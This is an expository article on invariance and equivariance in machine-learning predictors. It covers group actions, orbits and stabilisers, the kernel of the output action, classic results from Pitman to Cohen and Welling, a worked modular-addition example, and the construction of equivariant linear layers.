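# Equivariance versus invariance in learned predictors: when outputs should change predictably with their inputs

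## What invariance and equivariance mean

A learned predictor is a function f that a computer fits to examples. It takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns an output f(x), such as the name of the object in it. People often know in advance how a change to the input should affect the output. For example, shifting a photograph of a cup sideways should not change the name returned. A predictor is *invariant* to a transformation if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. It is *equivariant* if transforming the input changes the output by a fixed, known rule.

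Whether a predictor should be invariant or equivariant depends on its task. If everything in the cup photograph shifts ten pixels to the right, a classifier, which names the object, should still return "cup". A segmentation model, which labels each pixel as cup or background, should return a mask that has also moved ten pixels to the right. If the mask stayed where it was, it would cover a strip of tablecloth and miss a strip of cup. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter, groups segmentation with other equivariant problems in computer vision, such as finding keypoints, whose positions and orientations have to follow the image.

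Chemistry has a similar pair of tasks. The input is a list of atom positions in space, and the choice of axes is arbitrary. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) explains that a molecule's predicted energy must therefore stay the same when the molecule turns, while the predicted forces on its atoms must turn with it. A toy example is a molecule of two atoms joined by a spring with rest length 1 and stiffness 1. When the atoms are 2 apart, the stored energy is ½(2 − 1)² = 0.5. With one atom at the origin and the other at (2, 0, 0), the force on the second atom is (−1, 0, 0), toward the first. If the molecule turns by 90 degrees, so that the second atom sits at (0, 2, 0), the energy is still 0.5, and the force becomes (0, −1, 0), which is the old force turned by 90 degrees.

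Because rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, the forces must rotate with the molecule. Forces are the negative gradient of the energy, so they point in the direction in which the energy falls fastest. If E(Rx) = E(x) for a rotation matrix R, then differentiating both sides gives Rᵀ∇E(Rx) = ∇E(x), and since the transpose of a rotation matrix is its inverse, ∇E(Rx) = R∇E(x). Likewise, renumbering the atoms leaves the energy unchanged and puts the list of forces in the new order.

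### Groups and how they act

The mathematics of symmetry makes "transformation" and "fixed rule" exact. A *group* is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the inverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in sequence. For example, the rotations of a square grid by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of four, in which a 90-degree turn followed by a 270-degree turn is the same as doing nothing. The reorderings of n items form a group with n! members, so five atoms have 120 possible numberings. The group of all rotations in space is infinite.

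Real data can fit the definition only loosely. If a photograph is shifted far enough, the object slides off the edge and shifting back does not recover it. Gordon, in *Extension of the Group Invariance Theorem for Perceptrons*, illustrates the problem with a picture of a cat pushed off the page, and replaces groups with *groupoids*, in which some compositions are not allowed. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, take the more common approach and treat an image as a function on an infinite grid that is zero outside a finite region.

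An *action* is the rule by which each element of a group transforms the members of some set. The identity element must change nothing, and acting with h and then with g must have the same effect as acting once with their composition gh. One group can act on many different sets. For example, a 90-degree rotation can turn a point, an arrow or a picture, with a different rule for each.

Consider a picture with only four pixels, whose brightnesses are a, b, c and d. A quarter turn counterclockwise rearranges them:

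```
a b      becomes      b d
c d                   a c
```

Read row by row, the picture is the list (a, b, c, d), and the turned picture is (b, d, a, c). Multiplication by a matrix does the same job:

```
      0 1 0 0
P  =  0 0 0 1
      1 0 0 0
      0 0 1 0
```

This is a *permutation matrix*, with a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere, so it moves numbers around without altering them. Applying P twice gives (d, c, b, a), which is the picture turned upside down. Applying it four times restores the original. The matrices I (the identity), P, P² and P³ therefore compose in the same way as the four rotations.

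An action of this sort, in which the set is a vector space and each group element acts as an invertible matrix, is a *representation*. (In machine learning, the word also has an unrelated meaning, the features a network computes internally.) If ρ(g) is the matrix for g, then ρ must satisfy ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). A map between groups that preserves composition in this way is a *homomorphism*. The same four rotations have other representations. In one, the quarter turn acts on arrows in the plane as the 2×2 matrix R that takes (x, y) to (−y, x). In another, the trivial representation, every rotation acts as the identity.

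The *orbit* of an input is the set of all inputs that the group can turn it into. A four-pixel picture with one white pixel and three black ones has an orbit of four pictures, one for each position of the white pixel. A picture with two white pixels on a diagonal has an orbit of only two, because a half turn leaves it unchanged. The rotations that leave a picture unchanged are its *stabiliser*. The sixteen possible black-and-white pictures on this grid fall into six orbits: all black, one white pixel, two white pixels side by side, two on a diagonal, three white pixels, and all white.

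### The two definitions

Let a group G act on the inputs, and write g·x for the input x after the transformation g. A function f is *equivariant* if

f(g·x) = φ(g) f(x) for every g in G and every input x,

where φ(g) is the transformation of the outputs that goes with g. Transforming the input and then predicting must give the same result as predicting and then transforming the output. A function is *invariant* if f(g·x) = f(x) for every g and x. Invariance is thus the special case of equivariance in which φ(g) does nothing, whatever g is. In terms of orbits, an invariant function is one that takes a single value on each orbit.

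Three functions of the four-pixel picture show how much φ can vary while the input and the group stay the same. The first adds up the brightness. The second marks every pixel brighter than 0.5. The third computes an arrow from the centre toward the bright side by adding up the pixel positions (±1, ±1), each weighted by its brightness. Suppose only the top-left pixel is lit, with brightness 1, and a quarter turn of the picture moves the light to the bottom left.

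| Function | Output before | Output after | What φ(quarter turn) does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total brightness | 1 | 1 | nothing |
| Mask of bright pixels | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | multiplies by P |
| Arrow to the bright side | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | multiplies by R |

Many functions satisfy no such rule. One example is the function that reports whether an image's top row is brighter than its bottom row. The answer is yes for an image with a single lit pixel at the top left, and also for one with a single lit pixel at the top right. After the quarter turn, the first image has its lit pixel at the bottom left, so the answer becomes no. The second has its lit pixel at the top left, so the answer is still yes. The old answer and the turn don't determine the new answer, so this function is neither invariant nor equivariant under the four rotations.

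The output transformations must compose in the same way as the input transformations. Transforming the input by h and then by g changes the output by φ(h) and then by φ(g). The two steps together are the single transformation gh, which changes the output by φ(gh). Hence φ(gh) = φ(g)φ(h), so φ is a homomorphism from G into the transformations of the outputs. A homomorphism can send several elements of G to the identity, which leaves every output unchanged. These elements make up its *kernel*, which is all of G when the function is invariant.

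Neither the input nor the format of the output determines φ. Suppose a model returns two numbers for a weather station on a map, and someone rotates the map. Temperature and pressure should stay the same, but the components of the wind along the map's two axes should rotate as a vector. The type of a geometric quantity depends on how it transforms, so a list of two numbers can be a vector or a pair of unrelated scalars. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* traces this principle to the mathematician Hermann Weyl.

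Lippmann and Hamprecht work through the cross product, which takes two arrows in space and returns a third at right angles to both. The cross product behaves like any other arrow under rotations. But reversing all directions in space flips both input arrows and leaves their cross product unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. A model that predicts such a quantity therefore needs a different φ from one that predicts a force, and a test that used only rotations would not reveal the difference.

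Labels can also transform with the input. Mirroring a photograph of a "turn left" road sign changes the correct label to "turn right", even though the task is ordinary classification. So the common statement that classification is invariant holds only for some transformations and some sets of labels.

Invariance and equivariance matter in practice because they can affect how well a predictor does on new inputs. The *test error* of a predictor is its average error on examples not used in its training. A predictor *generalises* well if its test error is low, and one training method generalises better than another if it reaches a lower test error from the same training data.

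*Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* argues that, in principle, symmetry alone could let a classifier generalise from one labelled example per class. Swapping any two inputs with the same label, while leaving every other input unchanged, preserves all labels, so the swap is a symmetry of the task. Someone who knew every such symmetry could use them to carry the label of one example to every other member of its class. But knowing them all requires already knowing which inputs share a label. In practice, people use a limited group of symmetries that they can justify beforehand, such as shifts or rotations, and the model has to learn the rest.

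### Where the ideas came from

Statisticians used equivariance long before anyone trained a neural network. Suppose a set of measurements all contain the same unknown offset θ. If every measurement goes up by 5, a sensible estimate of θ should also go up by 5, which makes it equivariant under shifts. An estimate of the measurements' spread should be invariant, because shifting them all equally doesn't change how spread out they are. E. J. Pitman studied shift-equivariant estimators in 1939, and the one with the lowest expected squared error is now called the Pitman estimator. For normally distributed data with known variance, it is the average of the measurements.

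The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Pitman estimator* gives another case, in which each measurement equals θ plus a random delay that follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The Pitman estimator subtracts 1/n from the smallest of the n measurements and has variance 1/n². Subtracting 1 from the average of the measurements is also shift-equivariant and correct on average, but has variance 1/n. With 100 measurements, the typical errors are 0.01 for the Pitman estimator and 0.1 for the average minus 1. Equivariance rules out silly estimators, but the remaining ones can still differ greatly in accuracy.

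In machine learning, the idea goes back at least to Minsky and Papert's *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967). They analysed the perceptron, an early pattern recogniser that answers yes if a weighted sum of many yes-or-no features of a picture passes a threshold. They proved a *group invariance theorem* for any perceptron whose answer is invariant under a finite group of pixel rearrangements and whose set of features is closed under the same group. Some choice of weights then gives the same answers and assigns equal weight to any two features that the group can turn into each other.

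The proof sets the threshold at zero and starts with a picture for which the answer is yes, so the weighted total is positive. By invariance, every transformed copy of the picture also has a positive total, so the sum of all these totals is positive. Regrouping the terms of this sum gives each feature a new weight, which is the sum of the original weights over everything the group turns that feature into. These new weights are equal wherever the theorem requires. The same steps work for pictures with the answer no.

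On the four-pixel grid, rotations can carry any pixel to any other. If each feature depends on a single pixel, all four weights can therefore be set equal, and the perceptron's output depends only on the number of white pixels. It cannot distinguish two white pixels side by side from two on a diagonal, although these patterns lie in different orbits and an invariant function can give them different outputs.

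Minsky and Papert used the theorem to prove stronger limits. One concerns deciding whether the number of black pixels is odd, which is invariant under every reordering of the N pixels. By the theorem, the weight of a feature that checks whether every pixel in a set is black need depend only on the size of the set. The weighted sum of the features is then a polynomial in the number of black pixels, and its degree is at most the size of the largest set. To give the right answer, the polynomial must change sign N times as the number of black pixels goes from 0 to N, so its degree must be at least N. At least one feature must therefore depend on all N pixels.

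Interest in building symmetry into networks grew in the 1990s. Shawe-Taylor, in *Threshold Network Learning in the Presence of Equivalences*, derived an upper bound on the number of examples a network needs when some of its weights must be equal. Wood and Shawe-Taylor (1996), in *Representation Theory and Invariant Neural Networks*, gave a general method for building networks that are invariant under any finite group of linear transformations. They found that such networks generalised better than comparable ones without the invariance, and could learn faster.

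Cohen and Welling shifted the emphasis from invariance to equivariance. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, were already equivariant to shifts because they apply the same weights at every position. Cohen and Welling extended this weight sharing to quarter turns and reflections, so the features in each layer change in a known way when the image is turned or reflected. On rotated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits turned by random angles, their network misclassified 2.28% of the test images, the best result at the time.

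Later designs took the error much lower. *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019) reports error rates on the same digits of 2.87% for a conventional network, 1.02% for a network equivariant to four rotations, and 0.80% for one equivariant to twelve. Most of the improvement came with the first four rotations, and increasing the number to sixteen or twenty brought no further gain. However, Rotated MNIST is a favourable test because its makers rotated the digits themselves, so the symmetry holds almost by construction, except when a rotated 6 looks like a 9.

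## How paired input and output transformations restrict a function

Turning a 6 upside down gives a 9, so a correct digit classifier can't be invariant to half turns, but its labels may still change by a fixed rule. If the pictures show only the digits 0, 6, 8 and 9, in a typeface where each is still a digit after a half turn, then the half turn swaps the labels 6 and 9 and leaves 0 and 8 unchanged. The old label alone determines the new one, so the correct classifier for these pictures is equivariant under half turns, and φ(half turn) is the swap of 6 and 9.

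A digit's number of closed loops is 1 for 0, 6 and 9, and 2 for 8. A half turn never changes this number, so a function that counts loops is invariant. A function that reports whether the digit is even is neither invariant nor equivariant. It returns "even" for both 0 and 6, but after a half turn it returns "even" for the 0, which is still a 0, and "odd" for the 6, which has become a 9.

### When the labels have a transformation of their own

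Suppose a group G acts on the inputs of f, and nobody has specified how the labels should transform. Equivariance leaves only one candidate for φ(g), which is the rule that sends the label f(x) to the label f(g·x). This rule makes sense if it sends each label to a single place. In other words, inputs with equal labels must keep equal labels:

if f(x) = f(x′), then f(g·x) = f(g·x′), for all inputs x and x′ and every g in G.

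Two inputs that share a label must still share one after g transforms them both. If this fails for some pair, as it does for 0 and 6 when the label is "even" or "odd", no φ exists, because φ(g) would have to send one label to two different labels. If it holds, transforming by g gives every input with label y the same new label, and that label is φ(g)y. Cohen and Welling give the example of a network that maps two photographs of a face to the same output. If the network is equivariant, it must also give equal outputs when both photographs undergo the same transformation.

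As for any equivariant function, the resulting φ is a homomorphism on the labels that f outputs: φ(gh)f(x) = f(gh·x) = φ(g)f(h·x) = φ(g)φ(h)f(x). The identity element leaves every input unchanged, so it leaves each of these labels unchanged too. Therefore φ(g⁻¹) undoes φ(g), and each φ(g) permutes these labels. If a classifier has a class for the digit 7 but assigns no input to it, the equivariance condition doesn't determine where φ sends that class.

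Not every g needs to be checked. If g and h both pass the test, so does gh, because equal labels stay equal after h and again after g. For the four rotations of a picture, checking the quarter turn is enough. In an infinite group, inverses must be checked separately. Consider the function min(x, 0) on the integers, which returns x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. Adding 1 to the input passes the test, because inputs with label 0 still have label 0 afterwards. Subtracting 1 fails, because 0 and 1 share the label 0 but become −1 and 0, whose labels differ.

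Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift*, avoid groups partly because every transformation in a group must be reversible. If pictures show objects in a fixed range of sizes, a reversible "one size larger" would have to turn the largest object into the smallest. They require only that transformations can be composed and include one that changes nothing. The homomorphism argument still holds, but the output transformation φ(g) may then map different labels to the same one.

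For linear functions, the check on a single transformation becomes a matrix equation. Duan and Montúfar (2025) show in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* that when all elements of a group are powers of one element g, a matrix W is invariant if and only if W(I − ρ(g)) = 0. For example, if the matrix P is the quarter turn of the four-pixel picture, a single row of weights w = (w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄) is invariant when wP = w. This means (w₃, w₁, w₄, w₂) = (w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄), so all four weights must be equal.

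A function that never gives two inputs the same label passes the test for any group. In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) show that φ(g) then sends each label y to f(gx), where x is the one input with label y, and that no other action on the labels makes f equivariant. These transformations compose correctly, but they can be hard to guess from the labels. For example, if f(x) = x³ on the real line and the group consists of the shifts x → x + t, then φ(t) sends y to (∛y + t)³, so the shift by 1 sends 8 to 27 and 27 to 64.

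Knowing that a function is equivariant under *some* φ therefore tells us very little about it. *Disentangling Autoencoders (DAE)* (2022) uses this freedom in choosing φ. It notes that a compatible action on a network's internal features may not exist in general, and obtains one by pairing the encoder with a decoder that serves as its inverse. Equivariance restricts what a model can learn only when someone fixes φ in advance or confines it to a small family. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) mentions one natural family: if the outputs form a vector space, we can require φ(g) to be linear. The cubing function fails that requirement because (∛y + t)³ isn't linear in y.

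### What the kernel of φ leaves out

Suppose k is in the kernel of φ, so that φ(k) leaves every label unchanged. Then f(k·x) = φ(k)f(x) = f(x), so every equivariant function is invariant to the kernel of its φ. Any g outside the kernel changes at least one label, although it may leave others unchanged, as the half turn does with 0 and 8. Two transformations g and h have the same effect on the labels if and only if g = hk for some k in the kernel. Choosing between invariance and equivariance therefore amounts to choosing the kernel.

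In one example from chemistry, the kernel contains every rotation but no reflections. Some dissolved substances turn the plane of polarised light that passes through them, and chemists call the angle the *optical rotation*. Rotating a molecule doesn't change this angle, since the molecules in a liquid already point in every direction. Reflecting the molecule reverses the angle's sign, because the laws of electromagnetism hold equally well for a mirror image of the whole experiment, in which the mirror-image molecule turns the light by the same angle in the opposite direction.

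φ(g) multiplies the optical rotation by the determinant of g, which is 1 for rotations and −1 for reflections. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* lists the determinant as a standard example of a representation and says it records whether a transformation flips handedness. Its kernel is the group of rotations, so rotating a molecule leaves the angle unchanged. A model that is also invariant to reflections must return the same angle for a molecule and its mirror image. If the true angles are +10 and −10 degrees and both forms are equally common, the model's best answer under squared error is 0, which is always 10 degrees off. A model with the correct φ needs to learn only one of the two angles, because φ determines the other.

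A function with several outputs can have a different kernel for each output. Zhang and colleagues consider pictures that differ in two ways, such as handwritten digits in several colours. One set of transformations changes the colour and another changes the digit. The function that returns the colour is equivariant to the first set and invariant to the second, and the reverse is true of the function that returns the digit. A model that returns both labels is equivariant to all the transformations, although each label is unaffected by one of the two sets.

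Some combinations of ignoring and tracking are impossible. If k is in the kernel of φ, then so is gkg⁻¹ for every g, because φ(gkg⁻¹) = φ(g)φ(k)φ(g)⁻¹ = φ(g)φ(g)⁻¹, which is the identity. For example, an equivariant function of objects in space cannot ignore turns about the vertical axis and track all other rotations. If k is a turn about the vertical axis, then gkg⁻¹ is a turn by the same angle about the axis to which g carries the vertical. The function would therefore have to ignore turns about every axis, and every rotation in space is a turn about some axis. The height of a point is invariant under the smaller group of turns about the vertical, but it has no φ for the full rotation group, because tilting space can move two points at equal heights to different heights.

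The restriction on kernels is severe when the input is a list and the group consists of all its reorderings. For n ≥ 5 items, only three kernels are possible, by a standard theorem of group theory: the identity alone, the even reorderings (those that an even number of swaps can produce), and all n! reorderings. Consider an orbit of m < n labels, meaning all the labels that φ can turn one label into. These labels can be rearranged in only m! ways, fewer than n!, so two different reorderings must have the same effect on them. The kernel of the action on this orbit is therefore larger than the identity alone, so it contains every even reordering. All odd reorderings must then act on the orbit in the same way, so it has at most two labels, which either stay fixed or swap.

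With five or more inputs, an orbit of three or four labels can't occur. An orbit of two labels can. For example, a list of distinct numbers can be labeled by whether sorting it takes an odd or even number of swaps, and swapping any two items flips that label. An orbit of n labels occurs when the label is the position of the largest number in a list of n, since the label changes as that number moves. But a classifier that assigns lists of ten measurements to three diagnoses has only two options. Either it is invariant to reordering, or odd reorderings swap two of the diagnoses and leave the third unchanged, which would rarely be useful.

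Four tennis players can split into two doubles teams in three ways, and a function could return the split that gives the most even match (ignoring ties). Renumbering the players can rearrange these three possible outputs in all six ways. Four of the renumberings, which make up the kernel, leave every split unchanged. One of them swaps player 1 with player 2 and player 3 with player 4.

### One value per orbit

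Once φ is fixed, it's possible to say exactly how much freedom f has left. Choose one input x₀ from each orbit. Every other input in the orbit has the form g·x₀, and equivariance gives

f(g·x₀) = φ(g)f(x₀).

The values at the chosen inputs therefore determine f everywhere. They can't all be chosen freely, though. Suppose s is in the stabiliser of x₀, so that s·x₀ = x₀. Then

φ(s)f(x₀) = f(s·x₀) = f(x₀),

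which means that s must leave the output unchanged too. Smidt, Geiger and Miller (2020), in *Finding symmetry-breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks*, give this short proof and identify the result with Curie's principle from physics, by which any asymmetry in an effect must already be present in its causes. Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, state it as a condition on a single example: an equivariant function can satisfy f(x) = y only if the stabiliser of y contains the stabiliser of x.

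The only condition on f(x₀) is that the stabiliser of x₀ leaves it unchanged. For any such value y₀, setting f(g·x₀) = φ(g)y₀ defines an equivariant function on the orbit. The definition is consistent because if g·x₀ = h·x₀, then h⁻¹g is in the stabiliser of x₀, so φ(h⁻¹g)y₀ = y₀, and applying φ(h) to both sides gives φ(g)y₀ = φ(h)y₀. The function is equivariant because f(hg·x₀) = φ(hg)y₀ = φ(h)f(g·x₀).

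Under this condition, a molecule that coincides with its own mirror image after a rotation must have an optical rotation y of 0, because some reflection in the group leaves the molecule unchanged, so y = −y. If a printed 8 looks identical upside down, a classifier with the correct φ can't label it 6 or 9, because a half turn swaps those labels but leaves the image unchanged. The classifier might still mislabel the 8 as a 0.

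There are 16 black-and-white pictures with four pixels. If a function f takes one of them and returns a picture of the same kind, with no other restriction, each of the 16 inputs can have any of 16 outputs, so there are 16¹⁶ = 2⁶⁴ possible functions. The inputs fall into six orbits under the four rotations. An invariant function assigns a single output to each orbit, and that output can be any of the 16 pictures, so there are 16⁶ = 2²⁴ invariant functions.

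For an equivariant function whose output rotates with its input, the symmetric inputs restrict the choice further:

| Orbit of inputs | Rotations in the stabiliser | Allowed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| All black | all four | 2 |
| One white pixel | none but the identity | 16 |
| Two white pixels side by side | none but the identity | 16 |
| Two white pixels on a diagonal | identity and half turn | 4 |
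| Three white pixels | none but the identity | 16 |
| All white | all four | 2 |

Multiplying the last column gives 65,536, or 2¹⁶. In this example, there are fewer equivariant functions than invariant ones, even though invariance is often described as the stricter requirement. In both cases we choose one value per orbit, but for an invariant function that value can be any output, because φ leaves every output unchanged and so every output passes the stabiliser test.

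Training can't overcome the stabiliser condition. Smidt and colleagues trained one equivariant network to deform a rectangle into a square and another to deform a square into a rectangle. The first learned its task quickly and accurately, but the second never succeeded, however long they trained it. A quarter turn leaves the square unchanged but turns a horizontal rectangle into a vertical one, so the network could not favour either rectangle. Its output at each corner had two equal peaks, one for each rectangle.

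Equivariance can force a model that must return a single number to give a wrong answer. Xie and Smidt use the energy curve U(x) = (x² − 1)², which has two lowest points, at −1 and 1. Reflecting the line leaves the curve unchanged, so an equivariant network that reads the curve and returns a position must return a number equal to its own negative. The only such number is 0, halfway between the two correct answers, where the energy is 1, higher than anywhere else between them. One way to fix this is to give the network an extra input that distinguishes the two low points.

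The same obstacle affects *canonicalisation*, which moves each input to a standard pose before predicting. One way is to use a function that returns a group element recording the input's pose, so that turning the input by g multiplies the element by g. Multiplying a group element by anything other than the identity changes it, so only the identity leaves the output fixed. As Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning*, an equivariant function therefore cannot return a single group element for a symmetric input. A plain square, for instance, has four equally good choices of upright orientation.

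*SymmPI* (2023), a paper on prediction for data with symmetries, studies a weaker property than equivariance. A function is *distributionally* equivariant if applying a random group element to the input and then the function gives the same distribution of outputs as applying the function first and then a random group element. For a finite group and a chosen pair of input and output, this requires only that the number of elements in the input's stabiliser divide the number in the output's. Suppose the group contains left-right and up-down flips, the input's only symmetry is the left-right flip, and the output's only symmetry is the up-down flip. Both stabilisers have two elements, so a distributionally equivariant function can map this input to this output, even though an equivariant function can't because its output must keep every symmetry of the input.

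### Equivariance as invariance under a smaller group

Many equivariant functions have one output for each item in a list, such as each runner's chance of winning a race, given every runner's speed. Renumbering the runners renumbers the chances in the same way. Write the inputs as x₁, …, xₙ and the outputs as y₁, …, yₙ, and consider the first output on its own, as a function h of all the inputs. Any reordering that keeps runner 1 in place leaves y₁ unchanged, so h is invariant to reorderings of the other n − 1 inputs. Swapping runner 1 with runner i brings yᵢ into first place. Hence

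yᵢ = h(xᵢ; all the other inputs) for every i,

and the n outputs are one function used n times. If h returns a runner's own speed divided by the total, then speeds of 1, 1 and 2 give chances of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Sannai, Takai and Cordonnier (2024), in *Decomposition of Equivariant Maps via Invariant Maps*, prove this and its converse: starting from any h that ignores the order of its other inputs, the formula produces an equivariant function.

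The result extends to any group that moves outputs between positions. The positions fall into orbits, and each orbit needs one function, which must be invariant under the stabiliser of a chosen position, meaning the transformations that keep that position in place. Consider a model that labels each pixel of a 3×3 picture as object or background, and is equivariant to the four rotations. The nine output pixels form three orbits: the centre, the four corners and the four edge pixels. Every rotation keeps the centre in place, so the function for the centre must be invariant to all four. Only the identity rotation keeps a corner in place, so the function for the top-left corner can be any function. Applying that same function to rotated copies of the picture gives the outputs for the other three corners. The edge pixels work the same way, with a function of their own.

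This result concerns the stabilisers of output positions, whereas the earlier condition concerned those of inputs, and both restrictions apply. If the 3×3 picture is symmetric under the half turn, the function for the top-left corner gives opposite corners the same label, because its input is the same picture for both.

Sannai and colleagues use the reduction to turn theorems about invariant models into theorems about equivariant ones. Researchers had already shown that certain networks can approximate any continuous function that is invariant to reordering, but then needed separate, harder proofs for the equivariant case. With the reduction, if a network approximates h to within ε on every allowed input, then each output yᵢ is also correct to within ε, because it comes from applying the same network to a reordered input. This requires the set of allowed inputs to contain all reorderings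 of its members.

The construction can also reduce the number of weights. For reorderings, Sannai and colleagues consider networks of this kind whose first hidden layer has n² groups of features, n for each output. If each input and each group consists of a single number, an unconstrained first layer needs n³ weights, or 1,000 for ten items. Equivariance reduces that to 5, whatever n is. However, the theorem as they state it covers only groups of transformations that move outputs between positions. It applies to renumbering atoms, which moves whole forces from one atom to another, but not to rotating a molecule, which mixes the components of each force.

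### Counting with modular addition

All these restrictions can be counted for addition on a seven-day cycle. Let a and b be whole numbers from 0 to 6, and let f(a, b) be the remainder when a + b is divided by 7. For example, f(5, 4) = 2. Someone who knows nothing about f has to fill in a table of 7 × 7 = 49 entries, each a number from 0 to 6.

The group consists of the 49 pairs (s, t) that send (a, b) to (a + s, b + t), with all sums taken modulo 7. Each pair changes a + b by s + t, so φ(s, t) adds s + t to the label. The kernel consists of the seven pairs (s, −s). For example, moving 2 from b to a doesn't change the total.

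Suppose we know only that f is invariant to the kernel. The kernel can turn (a, b) into any other pair with the same sum, so the 49 inputs fall into seven orbits of seven, and the table has seven free entries. If we also know φ, we can use the full group, which can turn any pair into any other, so there is a single orbit. Only the identity leaves a pair unchanged, so the stabiliser condition excludes no labels, and the table has one free entry. The label f(5, 4) = 2 therefore determines every other value. For example, adding (1, 2) to the input and 3 to the label gives f(6, 6) = 5.

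Invariance to the whole group would also leave one free entry, and so seven possible functions. But restricting a model more tightly helps only if the true function satisfies the restriction. The seven invariant functions are all constant and all wrong, whereas the seven equivariant functions are a + b + c for c from 0 to 6, one of which is right.

The number of random examples that a learner needs follows from the orbits. Suppose each example is a pair drawn at random, with repeats allowed. To know f everywhere using only invariance to the kernel, the learner must see all seven sums. The first example always shows a new sum. After that, the chance that an example shows a new one is 6/7, then 5/7, and so on down to 1/7. The average number of draws is therefore

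7/7 + 7/6 + 7/5 + 7/4 + 7/3 + 7/2 + 7/1 ≈ 18.15.

The same calculation for all 49 entries gives about 219 examples. These figures are for determining every entry with certainty. Seven examples determine, on average, about 66% of the table for a learner with kernel invariance and about 13% for one with no symmetry.

Knowing the kernel alone thus reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 12, and also knowing how the labels move reduces it by a further factor of 18. In the second case, a single example also determines the labels of all the other sums. These counts are enough in principle, but a trained network may need many more examples if nothing leads it to a function with the right symmetry.

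A learner might know that the labels shift by some fixed rule without knowing the rule. Suppose φ(s, t) adds αs + βt to the label, for unknown numbers α and β from 0 to 6. Applying this to the input (0, 0) gives

f(a, b) = c + αa + βb,

where c = f(0, 0). There are now three unknowns and 7³ = 343 possible functions. Three examples are enough to find the right one, provided that they are in *general position*, which here means that the three input pairs do not lie on one line modulo 7.

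If f has the form f(x, y) = αx + βy + c modulo 7, the examples f(1, 2) = 3, f(2, 4) = 6 and f(3, 5) = 1 determine it. Subtracting the first example from the second gives α + 2β = 3, and subtracting it from the third gives 2α + 3β = −2, which is 5 modulo 7. Doubling the first equation gives 2α + 4β = 6, and subtracting the second equation gives β = 1. Then α = 1 and c = 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, so f is ordinary addition modulo 7. The learner has found the label transformation, and with it the kernel, from the same three examples that determined the function. A third example of f(3, 6) = 2 would have added nothing, because (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) lie on a line and the first two examples already imply the third value.

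| What the learner knows in advance | Possible functions | Random examples needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7⁴⁹ | 219 |
| f is invariant to the pairs (s, −s) | 7⁷ | 18 |
| φ adds αs + βt, with α and β unknown | 7³ | 3.2 |
| φ adds s + t | 7 | 1 |

The 3.2 is the sum of the average waits for each useful example. The first example is always useful. The second must differ from the first, which happens with probability 48/49, and the third must avoid the seven points on the line through the first two, which happens with probability 42/49. The total is 1 + 49/48 + 49/42 ≈ 3.19. The learner therefore needs about two extra examples because it doesn't know α and β. If it also knew the kernel, it would need one fewer. If f is invariant to (s, −s), then αs − βs = 0 for every s, so α = β, and any two examples with different sums are enough.

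## How a model is made equivariant

A known symmetry can reduce the number of weights a neural network has to fit, because designers can restrict each layer to weights that satisfy the equivariance condition. They can also leave the network unconstrained and make its output equivariant by averaging over transformed inputs or by moving each input to a standard pose. If the desired output is a gradient, such as a force, it is enough to differentiate the output of an invariant network.

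### Linear layers

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and then applies a nonlinear function. Let the group act on the layer's input through matrices ρ_in(g) and on its output through matrices ρ_out(g), which take the place of φ(g). Multiplication by W is equivariant if

W ρ_in(g) = ρ_out(g) W for every g in G.

A matrix that satisfies this condition is an *equivariant linear map*, or *intertwiner*. The condition is a set of linear equations in the entries of W, so a designer can solve it once and then train only over the solutions. The designer needs to solve it only for a few *generators*, elements whose products and inverses give the whole group. For example, the quarter turn generates all four rotations.

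Suppose the input is four numbers arranged in a circle, and the group consists of the cyclic shifts. The single generator S moves every number one place along and the last number to the front. The entry of WS in row i and column j is W_{i,j+1}, and the corresponding entry of SW is W_{i−1,j}, counting positions modulo 4. Setting them equal shows that an entry stays the same when its row and column both go up by one. Each diagonal therefore holds a single value, wrapping around at the edges:

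```
      c0 c3 c2 c1
W  =  c1 c0 c3 c2
      c2 c1 c0 c3
      c3 c2 c1 c0
```

This is a *circulant* matrix. Output i is the sum of c_{i−j} x_j over all j, which is a convolution of the input with the filter c. For example, setting c₀ = 1, c₁ = −1 and the other two to zero subtracts from each number the one before it. The input (0, 3, 5, 5) then gives (−5, 3, 2, 0), and the shifted input (5, 0, 3, 5) gives (0, −5, 3, 2), which is the old output shifted. *Equivariant non-linear maps for neural networks on homogeneous spaces* (Nyholm, Carlsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the same argument for continuous positions. Convolutional networks can therefore use the same weights at every position without ruling out any shift-equivariant linear map, though small filters, a separate design choice, do rule some out.

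Now let the group contain all reorderings of n inputs. The condition becomes W_{π(i),π(j)} = W_{i,j} for every reordering π. Some reordering carries any position to any other, so all the diagonal entries are equal. Some reordering also carries any pair of different positions to any other such pair, so all the remaining entries are equal too. Hence

W = aI + b11ᵀ,

where 1 is a column of n ones and 11ᵀ is a matrix full of ones. Output i is a·xᵢ + b(x₁ + … + xₙ), a combination of the item's own value and the total. With a = 1 and b = −1/n, for instance, the layer subtracts the average from every item.

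### Counting the free weights

The number of free weights follows from the traces of the matrices, without solving any equations. The trace of ρ(g), which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is the *character* χ(g) of the representation. For a finite group and real matrices, the number of free weights is the inner product of the two characters:

(1/|G|) Σ_g χ_in(g) χ_out(g).

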